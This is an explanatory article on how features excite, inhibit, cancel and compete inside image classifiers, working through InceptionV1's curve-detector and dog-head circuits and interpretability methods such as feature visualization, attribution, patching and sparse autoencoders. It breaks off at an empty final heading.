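# How Features Branch, Cancel and Compete Inside Image Classifiers

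## How a classifier combines features into a prediction

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "minivan". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their answer through many steps of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. Between the pixels and the answer, the network computes many intermediate quantities, some of which track something recognisable, like an edge, a patch of fur or a wheel. These are usually called features. When a network answers "beagle", some of its features raised the score of that answer and others lowered it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which did which by studying the computation inside the network as well as its inputs and outputs.

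### From pixels to class scores

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional network processes this grid in layers of filters, which are small blocks of weights, say three pixels by three. The network lays a filter over one spot, multiplies every number under it by the matching weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and records the result. It then shifts the filter along and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the grid. The results form a new grid that maps how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. Researchers call a filter and its map a channel or a neuron, and they call its value at a given place its activation. Filters in the next layer take the maps of all the neurons in the previous layer as input, so they can respond to arrangements of simpler patterns.

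Most of these networks apply ReLU (rectified linear unit) to each neuron's weighted sum. ReLU(x) = max(0, x), so a negative sum becomes zero and a positive sum stays the same. Without a nonlinear function between layers, a stack of layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum. Because ReLU activations are never negative, a positive weight can only raise the sum of the neuron that receives the activation, which is called excitation, and a negative weight can only lower it, which is called inhibition.

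The last layer has one output per class and no ReLU. Each output is a raw score called a logit, which *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes as the evidence for that class. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities add up to one. For example, the probability of class 1 is e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …), where z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits.

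### Three networks

Most of the evidence about features in classifiers comes from a few networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The oldest is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They trained it on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It has five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters (weights and biases), and it beat earlier methods by a wide margin.

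InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, followed two years later. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the network, which is 22 layers deep and has a few ordinary convolutions followed by nine modules. Each module processes its input in four parallel parts: filters one pixel wide, filters three wide, filters five wide, and a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. It then stacks the four sets of maps without adding them together. Interpretability researchers label the modules mixed3a to mixed5b. The first produces 256 maps of 28 by 28 positions, and the last produces 1,024 maps of 7 by 7. The network averages each of those 1,024 maps down to a single number, and every logit is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a bias. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a determined group to examine one at a time, which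 is a large part of why so many hand-traced circuits come from it.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer, which largely does without convolution. The model cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and treats the patches as a language model treats words. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224 by 224 pixel picture yields 196 patches. The model also has one extra list, the class token, which belongs to no patch. In every layer, attention moves information between positions, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the numbers already there, so each position carries a running sum, and an analyst can ask what each part contributed to it. The logits come from the final state of the class token. Features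 in the running sum can be negative, unlike activations after a ReLU, so whether a feature excites or inhibits depends on the sign of its activation multiplied by the weight.

### Features, circuits and three claims

A feature is a quantity inside the network that tracks some property of the image. It can be a single neuron or a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons in a layer. Sometimes it has to be a direction, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

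The term "circuit" goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which defines it as a subgraph of the network, meaning a set of features and the weighted connections between them in the original network. In a convolutional network, each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, so it shows where an earlier feature excites or inhibits a later one and how strongly. Later work uses the term more loosely. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the nodes of a circuit may also be whole components, such as an attention block.

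Olah and colleagues put forward three claims, and called them speculative:

- **Features.** Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, they correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
- **Universality.** Analogous features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

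"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" models its three claims about neural networks on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. The paper argues that it is worth stating a strong version of an idea one may believe, even if it might be false. A circuit can be tested directly, since anyone who understands it should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

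Researchers have since qualified all three claims. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings but has known counterexamples. Their survey, which draws heavily on work on language models, reports that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to account for. Olah and colleagues admitted in 2020 that their evidence for universality was anecdotal. Barez and colleagues report decent support for the weak version of that claim, in which different networks arrive at similar algorithms, and much less for the strong version, in which the networks' internal representations also converge.

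### Branching, cancellation and competition

"Branching" can mean several things in a network. First, the architecture can branch. Each InceptionV1 module has four parallel parts, and a filter in one part cannot use another part's output until the module joins them. Strictly, "branch" means a part like this. Second, training can produce parallel routes that nobody designed, such as one chain of neurons for dog heads that face left and another for dog heads that face right. "Pathway" is a better word for these routes. Third, a single feature can feed several later ones. Curve detectors in InceptionV1, for example, contribute to detectors for circles and spirals, among others. A feature can also excite some of the later features it feeds and inhibit the rest.

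Two features can compete by inhibiting each other through negative weights, so that a strong response in either keeps the other low. Classes can also compete without any weight connecting them, because softmax makes their probabilities add up to one.

An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose a neuron responds to dog heads and reads three earlier features: floppy ears (a), fur (b) and whiskers (c). It computes

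ReLU(1.0a + 0.8b − 1.5c − 0.2).

Ears and fur excite the unit, whiskers inhibit it, and the bias of −0.2 keeps it from firing on a faint trace of ear alone.

| Picture | a | b | c | Sum before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears and fur | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Ears, fur and whiskers | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
| None of the three | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

The middle row shows cancellation, in which positive and negative contributions to the same later feature offset each other. The ears and fur contribute as much as before, but the whiskers subtract 2.7, so the neuron does not activate. Its output is the same as for a picture with none of the three features. Someone who recorded only that output could not tell the two pictures apart, which is a good reason to look at the weights and inputs too.

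If the logits are 4.0 for "beagle" and 3.5 for "tabby cat", and we ignore the other classes, softmax gives "beagle" 62% of the probability that the two share. If a feature then adds 1.0 to the logit for "tabby cat", the share of "beagle" drops to 38% and the prediction flips. This happens only because the logit for "tabby cat" rose. The logit for "beagle" is still 4.0, and no feature inhibited it or cancelled another's contribution to it. The split depends only on the gap between the two logits, so a feature that adds the same amount to both doesn't change it.

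Cancellation and competition easily mix in a real network. The whisker feature could inhibit the dog-head neuron, which supports "beagle", and also excite the logit for "tabby cat". It would then lower the probability of "beagle" through both cancellation and competition. Tracing back from that probability combines the two effects. *Feature Visualization* notes a related problem, that the easiest way to raise the probability of a class is often to make the alternatives unlikely. Tracing back from each logit separately distinguishes cancellation from competition.

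### The basic tools

**Feature visualization** builds a picture that excites a neuron as much as possible. It starts from random noise, computes how each pixel should change to raise the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels slightly, and repeats. This tends to produce meaningless high-frequency patterns unless practitioners add constraints, such as small random shifts and rotations between steps. Whatever appears in the finished picture is there because it raised the activation, so the method gives causal evidence about the neuron. However, the picture usually excites the neuron far more than any photograph does, and it may show only one of several things the neuron responds to. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) found that networks process such pictures largely along different paths from natural images. It also showed that someone with access to a network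 can alter it to produce arbitrary visualizations while it treats photographs almost as before. Visualizations are therefore more useful for forming hypotheses about a neuron than for proving what it does on real pictures.

**Dataset examples** complement feature visualization. A researcher runs many photographs through the network and collects those that excite the neuron most, ideally along with some that excite it moderately or hardly at all. These show what the neuron responds to in practice, and can expose a second, unrelated trigger that a visualization missed. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that photographs helped participants predict a neuron's response better than synthetic pictures did. But if fur, snouts and floppy ears always appear together, photographs of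 dogs can't show which of them excites the neuron. In vision transformers, according to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), top examples explain a feature well only if it responds to one localized part of the picture.

**Attribution** estimates how much each earlier feature added to or subtracted from a later one in a particular picture. A common method multiplies the feature's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the later value changes as the feature changes. In the invented neuron, with a = 2, b = 1 and c = 1, the gradients are the weights, and the attributions are +2.0, +0.8 and −1.5. Together with the bias, they add up to the activation, 1.1. With c = 1.8, the method fails to show the cancellation. The neuron is silent and stays silent when any input changes slightly, so every gradient and every attribution is zero. Attributing to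 the sum before the ReLU fixes this and gives +2.0, +0.8 and −2.7. There is no such simple fix over many layers. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes around the current state, and multiplying it by the whole activation assumes that the same rate holds down to zero. Attribution is therefore only an estimate, but it is fast enough to screen thousands of connections at once.

**Ablation** measures a feature's effect by removing the feature, instead of estimating it. If c = 1.8, setting c to zero raises the neuron's activation from 0 to 2.6, which shows that the whiskers were inhibiting it. Removing the ears or the fur from the same picture changes nothing because the neuron was already silent, even though both contribute to the sum. The result also depends on the replacement value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average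 over a dataset slightly more principled than zero, which has no special meaning for most activations. Either choice can put the network into a state that no real picture would produce. A small effect is also weak evidence that a feature is unimportant, since in some networks a backup component partly takes over when the main one is removed.

**Activation patching** takes its replacement value from a second picture. The researcher runs the network on picture A and stores the activations, then runs it on picture B with one activation swapped for the stored one, and checks whether the output moves towards the output for A. If the two pictures differ in a single respect, the test isolates the features that carry the difference. The result can depend on the direction of the swap. Suppose picture A has ears, fur and no whiskers (a = 2, b = 1, c = 0) and picture B has fur, whiskers and no ears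 (a = 0, b = 1, c = 1.8). The neuron fires at 2.6 on A and does not fire on B. Copying only the ears from A into B has no effect, because the whiskers still outweigh them. Copying only the absence of whiskers raises the activation to 0.6, and copying both raises it to 2.6. In the other direction, removing the ears from A cuts the activation to 0.6, and adding the whiskers cuts it to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the swap into B as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the swap into A as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it; neither property implies the other. Patching also ignores whatever the two pictures share, here the fur, and its result holds only for pictures like the ones tested.

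**Sparse autoencoders** are useful because neurons may be the wrong units to trace. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations, a list of numbers h, as a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds h from z. A standard version is trained to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt list, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z, and λ sets how strongly training penalises nonzero entries. Each entry of z corresponds to a direction in the layer and is a candidate feature. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that the method has recovered object parts, textures and other attributes in vision models.

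That objective does not reward a feature for making sense to a human, though. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that the established measures of how interpretable these features are do not correlate with one another. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, still found polysemantic features among the learned ones. Barez and colleagues add that two autoencoders with different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, so any single list of features is one of several possible descriptions of the layer. Such a list also leaves out how the features affect one another. To study those effects, a researcher needs the weights, attribution, an intervention or a transcoder, which is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce a component's output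 from its input.

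## Curve detectors: excited by one orientation, inhibited by the opposite

The best-studied circuit in InceptionV1 ends in ten neurons of mixed3b, the second of the network's nine modules. Each neuron responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, at a different orientation. One fires for an arc like the top of a circle, another for an arc like the bottom, and the rest cover directions in between. Olah and colleagues use "curve detector" narrowly, excluding neurons that detect shapes built from curves, such as circles or spirals, and neurons for straight lines or sharp corners.

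Curve detectors make a good test case because they fall between features that almost everyone accepts, such as edge detectors, and features that many researchers doubt, such as detectors for ears or faces. They are only a few layers away from the pixels, so a patient researcher can trace the computation back to them. Curves are also easy to draw, so researchers can make as many test pictures as they need.

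### An arc built from shorter arcs

The main inputs to these neurons are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in mixed3a, the previous module. The filter connecting the two modules is 5×5, so the connection between an early curve detector and a later one is a grid of 25 weights, which is small enough to inspect by eye.

Olah and colleagues found that when the two neurons respond to the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid trace an arc in that orientation, and the weights around the arc are zero or slightly negative. A long arc is a chain of short ones, so the early detector can fire at every point along it. Each activation is then multiplied by a positive weight, and the sum is large. If the detector fires just as strongly at points scattered over the window, most activations are multiplied by weights near zero and the sum stays small. When the two orientations match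 only roughly, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the arc where the match is better.

Early detectors for the opposite orientation, half a turn away, have negative weights along the arc. These weights probably correct a flaw in the early detectors, which are in mixed3a and also fire weakly for curves opposite to their own orientation. Researchers call this secondary response an echo, and the curve detectors in mixed3b don't have it. To see how inhibition could remove the echo, suppose that T is an early detector for the tops of circles, B is one for the bottoms, and the late neuron computes ReLU(T − B).

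| Picture | T | B | Output with T alone | Output with T − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a circle | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Bottom of a circle | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Straight line | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The subtraction weakens the late neuron's response to the right curve and removes its response to the two wrong shapes. In real photographs, this kind of inhibition is visible only in the sum before the ReLU. The pictures that push the neuron mixed3b:379 furthest below zero contain curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation. Straight lines and pictures without arcs tend to leave the sum close to zero.

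### The same weights, rotated

If you turn the preferred orientations of two curve detectors by 90 degrees, the grid of weights between them also turns by 90 degrees, so one pair's grid is enough to predict the grids for other pairs. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls this pattern equivariance and demonstrates it on four curve detectors a quarter-turn apart, chosen for their clean weights and even spacing. Each late detector is excited by the early detector with the same orientation and inhibited by the one with the opposite orientation, and the arc of weights rotates from one detector to the next.

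The term comes from mathematics, where a function f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in some set. Here x is a patch of the picture, f(x) is the list of the ten curve detectors' activations, and g is a rotation by some number of tenths of a turn. The left side means rotating the picture and then reading the neurons. The right side means reading the neurons first and then shifting the list by the same number of places. In the network the two sides agree approximately. The matching condition on the weights is

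W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

where a and b are neurons at particular positions, and T replaces each of them with its rotated counterpart. To the extent that this holds, an explanation of one curve detector is an explanation of all ten.

A straight line looks the same after half a turn, but a curve does not. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) reproduced this difference using a relative of the sparse autoencoder trained on transformed copies of images. Curve features from mixed3b matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature matched itself after half a turn.

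Convolution makes a filter work the same way at every position, but nothing in InceptionV1's design requires rotated copies, which arose in training. To check that the families were real, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1, forcing half of the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and making the other half insensitive to rotation. They did not tune the network and its accuracy was "abysmal", but its version of mixed3b contained counterparts of the curve detectors and of several other rotated families. They count this as a successful prediction. The evidence is modest because it rests on one poorly performing network and on a judgement that its features resemble InceptionV1's.

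*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) offers a mathematical account of why such structure appears. It proves that if a whole network is equivariant and its parameters are identifiable, each of its layers is equivariant too. Identifiable roughly means that the network's behaviour determines its weights, apart from harmless changes such as renumbering the neurons. Photographs are mostly upright, so training on them does not require a classifier to treat every rotation alike, and the theorem can explain the curve family only approximately.

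The symmetry in InceptionV1 is imperfect too. Olah and colleagues warn that a family can lack a member, and that one neuron may be wired slightly differently from the others. A researcher who studies one curve detector and infers how the other nine work could miss such exceptions.

### Reading weights through a bottleneck

The network does not actually store the grids described above. Between mixed3a and the 5x5 filters of mixed3b there is a bottleneck, a layer of filters one position wide that squeezes the 256 maps of mixed3a into 32 to make the larger filters cheaper to run. Bottleneck neurons are often polysemantic because they pack so much into so few channels, which makes them poor stepping stones for an explanation. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, describe how to jump over them. If U(c, k) is the weight from neuron c in mixed3a to bottleneck neuron k,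 and V(k, p) is the weight from k to the curve detector at position p, the "expanded weight" is

W(c, p) = Σₖ U(c, k) · V(k, p).

In practice, they replace every nonlinear step with the closest linear one and take gradients through the network. This gives the same product, and they don't have to look up how the software stores the weights.

The formula leaves out the ReLU after the bottleneck. Suppose one bottleneck neuron computes ReLU(T − B), with T and B as above, and the curve detector multiplies the result by 2. The expanded weights are +2 for T and −2 for B. If T is 1 and B is 3, these weights give a contribution of −4, but the real contribution is 0 because the bottleneck neuron cannot go below zero. So a negative expanded weight can stand for two different mechanisms, which look the same in the grid of expanded weights. B may be switching off a bottleneck neuron that excites the curve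 detector, which can only remove that excitation. Or B may be driving a bottleneck neuron that has a negative weight to the curve detector, which can push the sum far below zero.

Expanded weights sometimes hide a connection altogether. Voss and colleagues give the example of mixed3b:345, a neuron that responds to the boundaries of objects. It takes input from detectors in mixed3a for fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other, and it responds whichever side the texture is on. A neuron for fine texture one layer further back excites some of these detectors and inhibits others at the same place. This neuron has a strong effect on the boundary detector, in a direction that depends on the rest of the picture, but the positive and negative routes cancel in the expanded weights. Taking the gradient for a particular picture is one way to recover the effect.

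Even where expanded weights are accurate, there are too many to read. Each curve detector has 6,400 of them, one for each of 256 input neurons at each of 25 positions. Researchers usually examine the largest weights and leave the many small ones unexplained. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much the small weights matter, but that polysemantic neurons suggest they could be important.

### Seven arguments that these neurons detect curves

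The weights make sense only if the labels on the neurons are right. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for the label "curve detector", several of them borrowed from the study of biological vision:

1. Feature visualization produces curves, so curves must be able to cause the neuron to fire.
2. The ImageNet photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain less perfect curves, or curves at a slightly different angle.
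3. Drawn curves excite the neuron only near the expected orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
4. If a researcher rotates a photograph that excites one curve detector, that neuron gradually stops firing and the next one in the family starts.
5. The weights from earlier layers spell out a way of detecting curves, with no sign of a second cause of firing among the weights that researchers understand.
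6. Later neurons that read the curve detectors respond to things made of curves, such as circles, spirals and rounded surfaces, and use the curve detectors as one would expect.
7. A person who sets all the weights by hand, following the algorithm found in the network, gets neurons that behave much like the originals.

To follow up the evidence from photographs, one team member studied the neuron mixed3b:379 by sorting more than 800 pictures by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and pictures with no curve, without seeing the activations. The labels separated cleanly by activation, and strong activations corresponded to curves. But the neuron fires in only about 11% of cases, usually weakly. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its average activation. The true share is probably higher, because the labeller missed subtle curves in some of the other pictures, but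 the result is still much less clear-cut than the top photographs suggest.

Some simple drawings of curves raised the detectors' activations to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. One weakness was that barely visible changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations.

Olah and colleagues conclude that curves cause these neurons to fire, that each neuron responds to its own orientation, and that any other cause, if one exists, is rare or weak.

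### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

The last of the seven arguments took the most work. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, traced the algorithm from the pixels to the curve detectors and then built their own version from its main ideas. The learned algorithm spans five layers:

1. The earliest neurons are Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or a stripe at a particular angle.
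2. The network combines Gabor filters of similar angles along a line into rough line detectors.
3. These feed better line detectors and the early curve detectors, whose positive weights follow short lines along an arc as the angle gradually changes.
4. The curve detectors in mixed3b combine the lines and the early curves.

At each step, positive weights connect the more complex shape to the simpler shapes along its tangent. Each family consists of rotated copies, which reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50. The network also gradually adds neurons for texture and colour, which help the final curve detectors respond to a curve whatever its surface looks like.

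*An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a conference talk by Olah (2020), describes a small Python program that filled in the hand-built version's weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, without training or copying weights from InceptionV1. Cammarata and colleagues then showed both networks drawn curves of varying radius and orientation. The artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across the range but were less robust to colour and texture, so at least some of the weights that the simple account leaves out are useful.

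*200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, gives the size of the natural circuit as around 50,000 parameters. It also reports that the researchers inserted the hand-coded neurons into the network and "(mostly)" recovered its original performance. This is weak evidence if the network loses little accuracy with the curve detectors set to zero, because even a poor replacement would then recover most of the performance. The comparison on drawn curves is therefore better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit, although it covers only the behaviour that the drawings test. Evidence that the two networks compute their responses in the same way has to come from the weights, because a close match in responses cannot show it.

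### How much depends on feature visualization

The main objection to this kind of work is that feature visualizations can mislead. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1. Its output neuron copies an existing "feather" neuron on photographs and an existing "donut" neuron on synthetic pictures. A classifier in the circuit distinguishes the two kinds of picture with 99.49% accuracy, and its output pushes one of two intermediate ReLU neurons below zero so that only the other passes on its signal. Optimizing a picture for the new neuron yields donuts, even though the neuron responds to feathers in photographs. When the researchers did the same for every neuron in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, which needs no classifier, they made all 512 neurons in a layer of a different network produce nearly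 identical visualizations without reducing that network's accuracy.

The team's test on an unmodified InceptionV1 matters more here, because nobody tampered with the curve detectors. They optimized a picture for each class and compared the activations it caused, layer by layer, with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The score was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. However, these pictures visualized the last layer. A visualization of a curve detector involves only the first few layers and shows a much simpler shape, so the low scores do not necessarily apply to it.

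Geirhos and colleagues also have a theoretical objection, which applies to any layer. We can infer little about a function's values elsewhere from where it peaks. They prove that for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a neuron's activation from its most and least exciting pictures and its activations on them can guarantee an error smaller than half the neuron's range, which is what always guessing the midpoint guarantees.

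On their own, the visualizations of curve detectors show that a curve can excite the neuron very strongly, but not how the neuron responds to ordinary pictures. The objection doesn't apply to the evidence from photographs, drawn curves and rotated photographs, because none of these are optimized pictures. Geirhos and colleagues point out that someone can also manipulate which photographs excite a neuron most, but that concern is about dishonest developers and does not apply here.

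Arguments from the weights are weaker than they look, because researchers often label the neurons at either end of a connection by their visualizations, which Voss and colleagues compare to variable names in a program. If a name is wrong, the algorithm read from the weights will be too. For curve detectors this risk is small, since the chain of connections is short and starts with filters whose weights apply directly to the pixels. The hand-built network reduces it further, because a badly misread algorithm would be unlikely to reproduce the neurons' responses to drawn curves.

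Researchers have tried to improve the visualizations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that people find them hard to use partly because they look unrealistic and partly because researchers present them on their own, and it recommends using them alongside other methods. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) guides the optimization with statistics from real images and reports that people understand the resulting pictures better. But even a perfectly clear picture of what excites a neuron most doesn't show what excites it weakly, and most of mixed3b:379's responses are weak.

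### Orientations that no single neuron covers

The ten curve detectors do not cover the circle evenly. A plot of their responses by orientation has two wide gaps near the top and smaller ones near the bottom. Double curve detectors, also in mixed3b, respond to curves in two very different orientations and partly fill the gaps. The missing detectors may exist as directions spread over several neurons, since otherwise it would be odd for a network to handle most orientations with dedicated neurons and a few with ambiguous ones.

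*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) found such directions with sparse autoencoders. For mixed3b, Gorton trained one on the part of the module with 5x5 filters, where the curve neurons cluster, with eight times as many features as neurons. Gorton sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet image, favoring strong ones because most positions produce only weak ones. Gorton then tested the learned features on drawn curves like those used for the neurons. Some features closely matched known curve detectors, while others responded to orientations in the gaps between them.

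These features may also explain part of the long tail of small weights. If several neurons together represent a curve orientation, a later neuron can detect that orientation through a small weight to each of them. A researcher who looked only at the largest weights would see a few connections to neurons that seem to represent something else.

Gorton also used the autoencoder to split existing neurons into features. The double curve detector mixed3b:359 split mainly into one feature for each of its two orientations and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. This fits the idea that the neuron stores two separate curve features,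 but the researcher chooses the penalty, so the trend alone cannot prove that the network treats them as separate. The same method split mixed3b:376, a boundary detector that favours fur on one side, into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and presents examples instead of a systematic test. The drawn curves show what the new features respond to, but not whether later layers use them. Testing that would require removing these directions and checking whether, for instance, the circle detectors get worse. The search was also incomplete, because an autoencoder trained only on the 5x5 part of mixed3b will miss some of the features that extend beyond it. When Gorton trained autoencoders on the whole of mixed3b, curve features were among those most concentrated in the 5x5 part, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80%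 of its positive weight there.

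## Left-facing and right-facing dog heads: two pathways that inhibit each other and then merge

Each curve detector responds to one orientation. To classify dogs, a network also needs features that respond regardless of orientation, because a beagle belongs to the same class whether it faces left or right. About a hundred ImageNet classes are dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for dog features, including heads. In their first article on circuits, Olah and colleagues traced a circuit among these neurons that processes left-facing and right-facing heads separately for several layers and then combines them.

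### Two cases and a union

The circuit spans four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. The first three contain two mirrored pathways, one for dogs facing left and one for dogs facing right. Features in each pathway excite later features in the same pathway and inhibit their counterparts in the other. Neurons in the same layer of InceptionV1 cannot affect each other, so a left-facing neuron lowers the input of a right-facing neuron in the next layer, and vice versa. In mixed4c, both pathways excite neurons that respond to a dog head facing either way.

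Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases" and the resulting neuron "multifaceted". The network detects each case separately, then combines them in a neuron that responds to any of them. The dog-head neuron is not polysemantic, since left-facing and right-facing heads are two views of the same thing.

The network could have used a much cruder neuron that responds to eyes, fur and a snout anywhere in its window. That neuron would also fire for dogs facing either way, but it would fire for a jumble of dog parts too. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had instead produced two pathways that merge.

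A small calculation shows what the separate cases make possible. Suppose that a head can face left or right, and that the neck can be on the left or the right of the head. A dog looking straight ahead has its neck on the side opposite its snout, so two of the four combinations are normal and two are wrong. Now suppose that a single neuron gives each of these four features a weight, adds up the weights of those present, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold t. To fire for both normal combinations, it needs

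w(faces left) + w(neck right) > t and w(faces right) + w(neck left) > t,

so the four weights must add up to more than 2t. To stay silent for both wrong combinations, it needs

w(faces left) + w(neck left) ≤ t and w(faces right) + w(neck right) ≤ t,

so the same four weights must add up to 2t or less. No set of weights can do both. The problem disappears if an earlier layer has one neuron for each normal combination and a later neuron responds to either of them.

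### Where the weights look for a head

The real circuit's connections contain this kind of spatial detail. Some neurons respond to a head with a neck, and their weights excite them only if the head is on the correct side. Olah and colleagues' later article on equivariance describes another mirrored pair in InceptionV1, which responds to a person beside an animal. Human detectors excite each of these neurons on the side where the person should be and inhibit it on the other, while other neurons, mainly dog detectors, do the opposite.

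In the union step, the final neuron's positive weights extend from the centre of its window in opposite directions for left-facing and right-facing heads. This lets the snouts converge on the same point, because the rest of a left-facing head lies to the right of its snout and the rest of a right-facing head lies to the left. If the weights were the same for both directions, the neuron would line up the middles of the heads, and the snouts would end up in different places.

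The article on equivariance returns briefly to this step and points out that the weights flip. In the notation used for curve detectors, the transformation T is now a reflection instead of a rotation. Reflection swaps the left-facing and right-facing detectors but leaves the final neuron as it is, so the matching condition becomes

W_left(x, y) = W_right(−x, y),

where x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of the window. As with curves, real weights satisfy the condition only approximately. Olah and colleagues found that mirrored pairs become common in the middle layers of InceptionV1, where rotated families become less prominent. That fits the training data, since photographs show dogs facing left and right but seldom upside down.

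### What three rounds of inhibition do

According to Olah and colleagues, the inhibition between the pathways sharpens the contrast between left and right and gives the circuit "some XOR like properties". XOR, or exclusive or, is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, unlike an ordinary OR, which is also true when both are.

An invented example shows how repeated inhibition produces this behaviour. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at one place in the picture. At each of three steps, the network computes both new values from the old ones:

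L becomes ReLU(L − 0.6R), and R becomes ReLU(R − 0.6L).

A final neuron then adds L and R.

| Input (L, R) | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Final sum | Sum without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.5) | (0.7, 0) | (0.7, 0) | (0.7, 0) | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0.8) | (0.52, 0.2) | (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 1.8 |
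| (1, 1) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.16, 0.16) | (0.064, 0.064) | 0.128 | 2 |

As long as both values stay above zero, each step multiplies their difference by 1.6 and their sum by 0.4. A small lead for one direction therefore grows relative to the total until the ReLU sets the weaker value to zero. In the third row, this happens in the first step. A left-facing head has eyes and fur like a right-facing one, so it could well cause a weak response in the wrong pathway, which a single round of inhibition removes.

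When the evidence is equal, neither side has a lead, so both shrink by 60% at every step. The final sum for (1, 1) is 0.128, about an eighth of the sum for (1, 0). Without inhibition it would be 2, the highest value in the table. The drop from (1, 0) to (1, 1) requires negative weights, because extra evidence could never lower the result with positive weights alone. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) argues that networks do not learn negative weights in order to produce large negative values, which the ReLU discards anyway.

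The example simplifies a lot by leaving out new excitation within each pathway and treating L and R as single numbers, although the real connections cover a window of positions. Two dogs at opposite ends of a photograph need not interfere with each other, since a filter only takes input from a small neighbourhood. The example applies to conflicting evidence close together, such as a head that seems to have a snout on each side.

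If a dog looks into the camera and its face gives moderate support to both directions, the two pathways will largely cancel, and the final neuron will receive little from either, although the picture plainly contains a dog head. The real circuit may avoid this problem because, as Olah and colleagues mention in a footnote, parts of heads also influence the later head detectors by routes that bypass the left and right pathways. They do not report how much of the final neuron's activation comes from each route.

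### How good the evidence is

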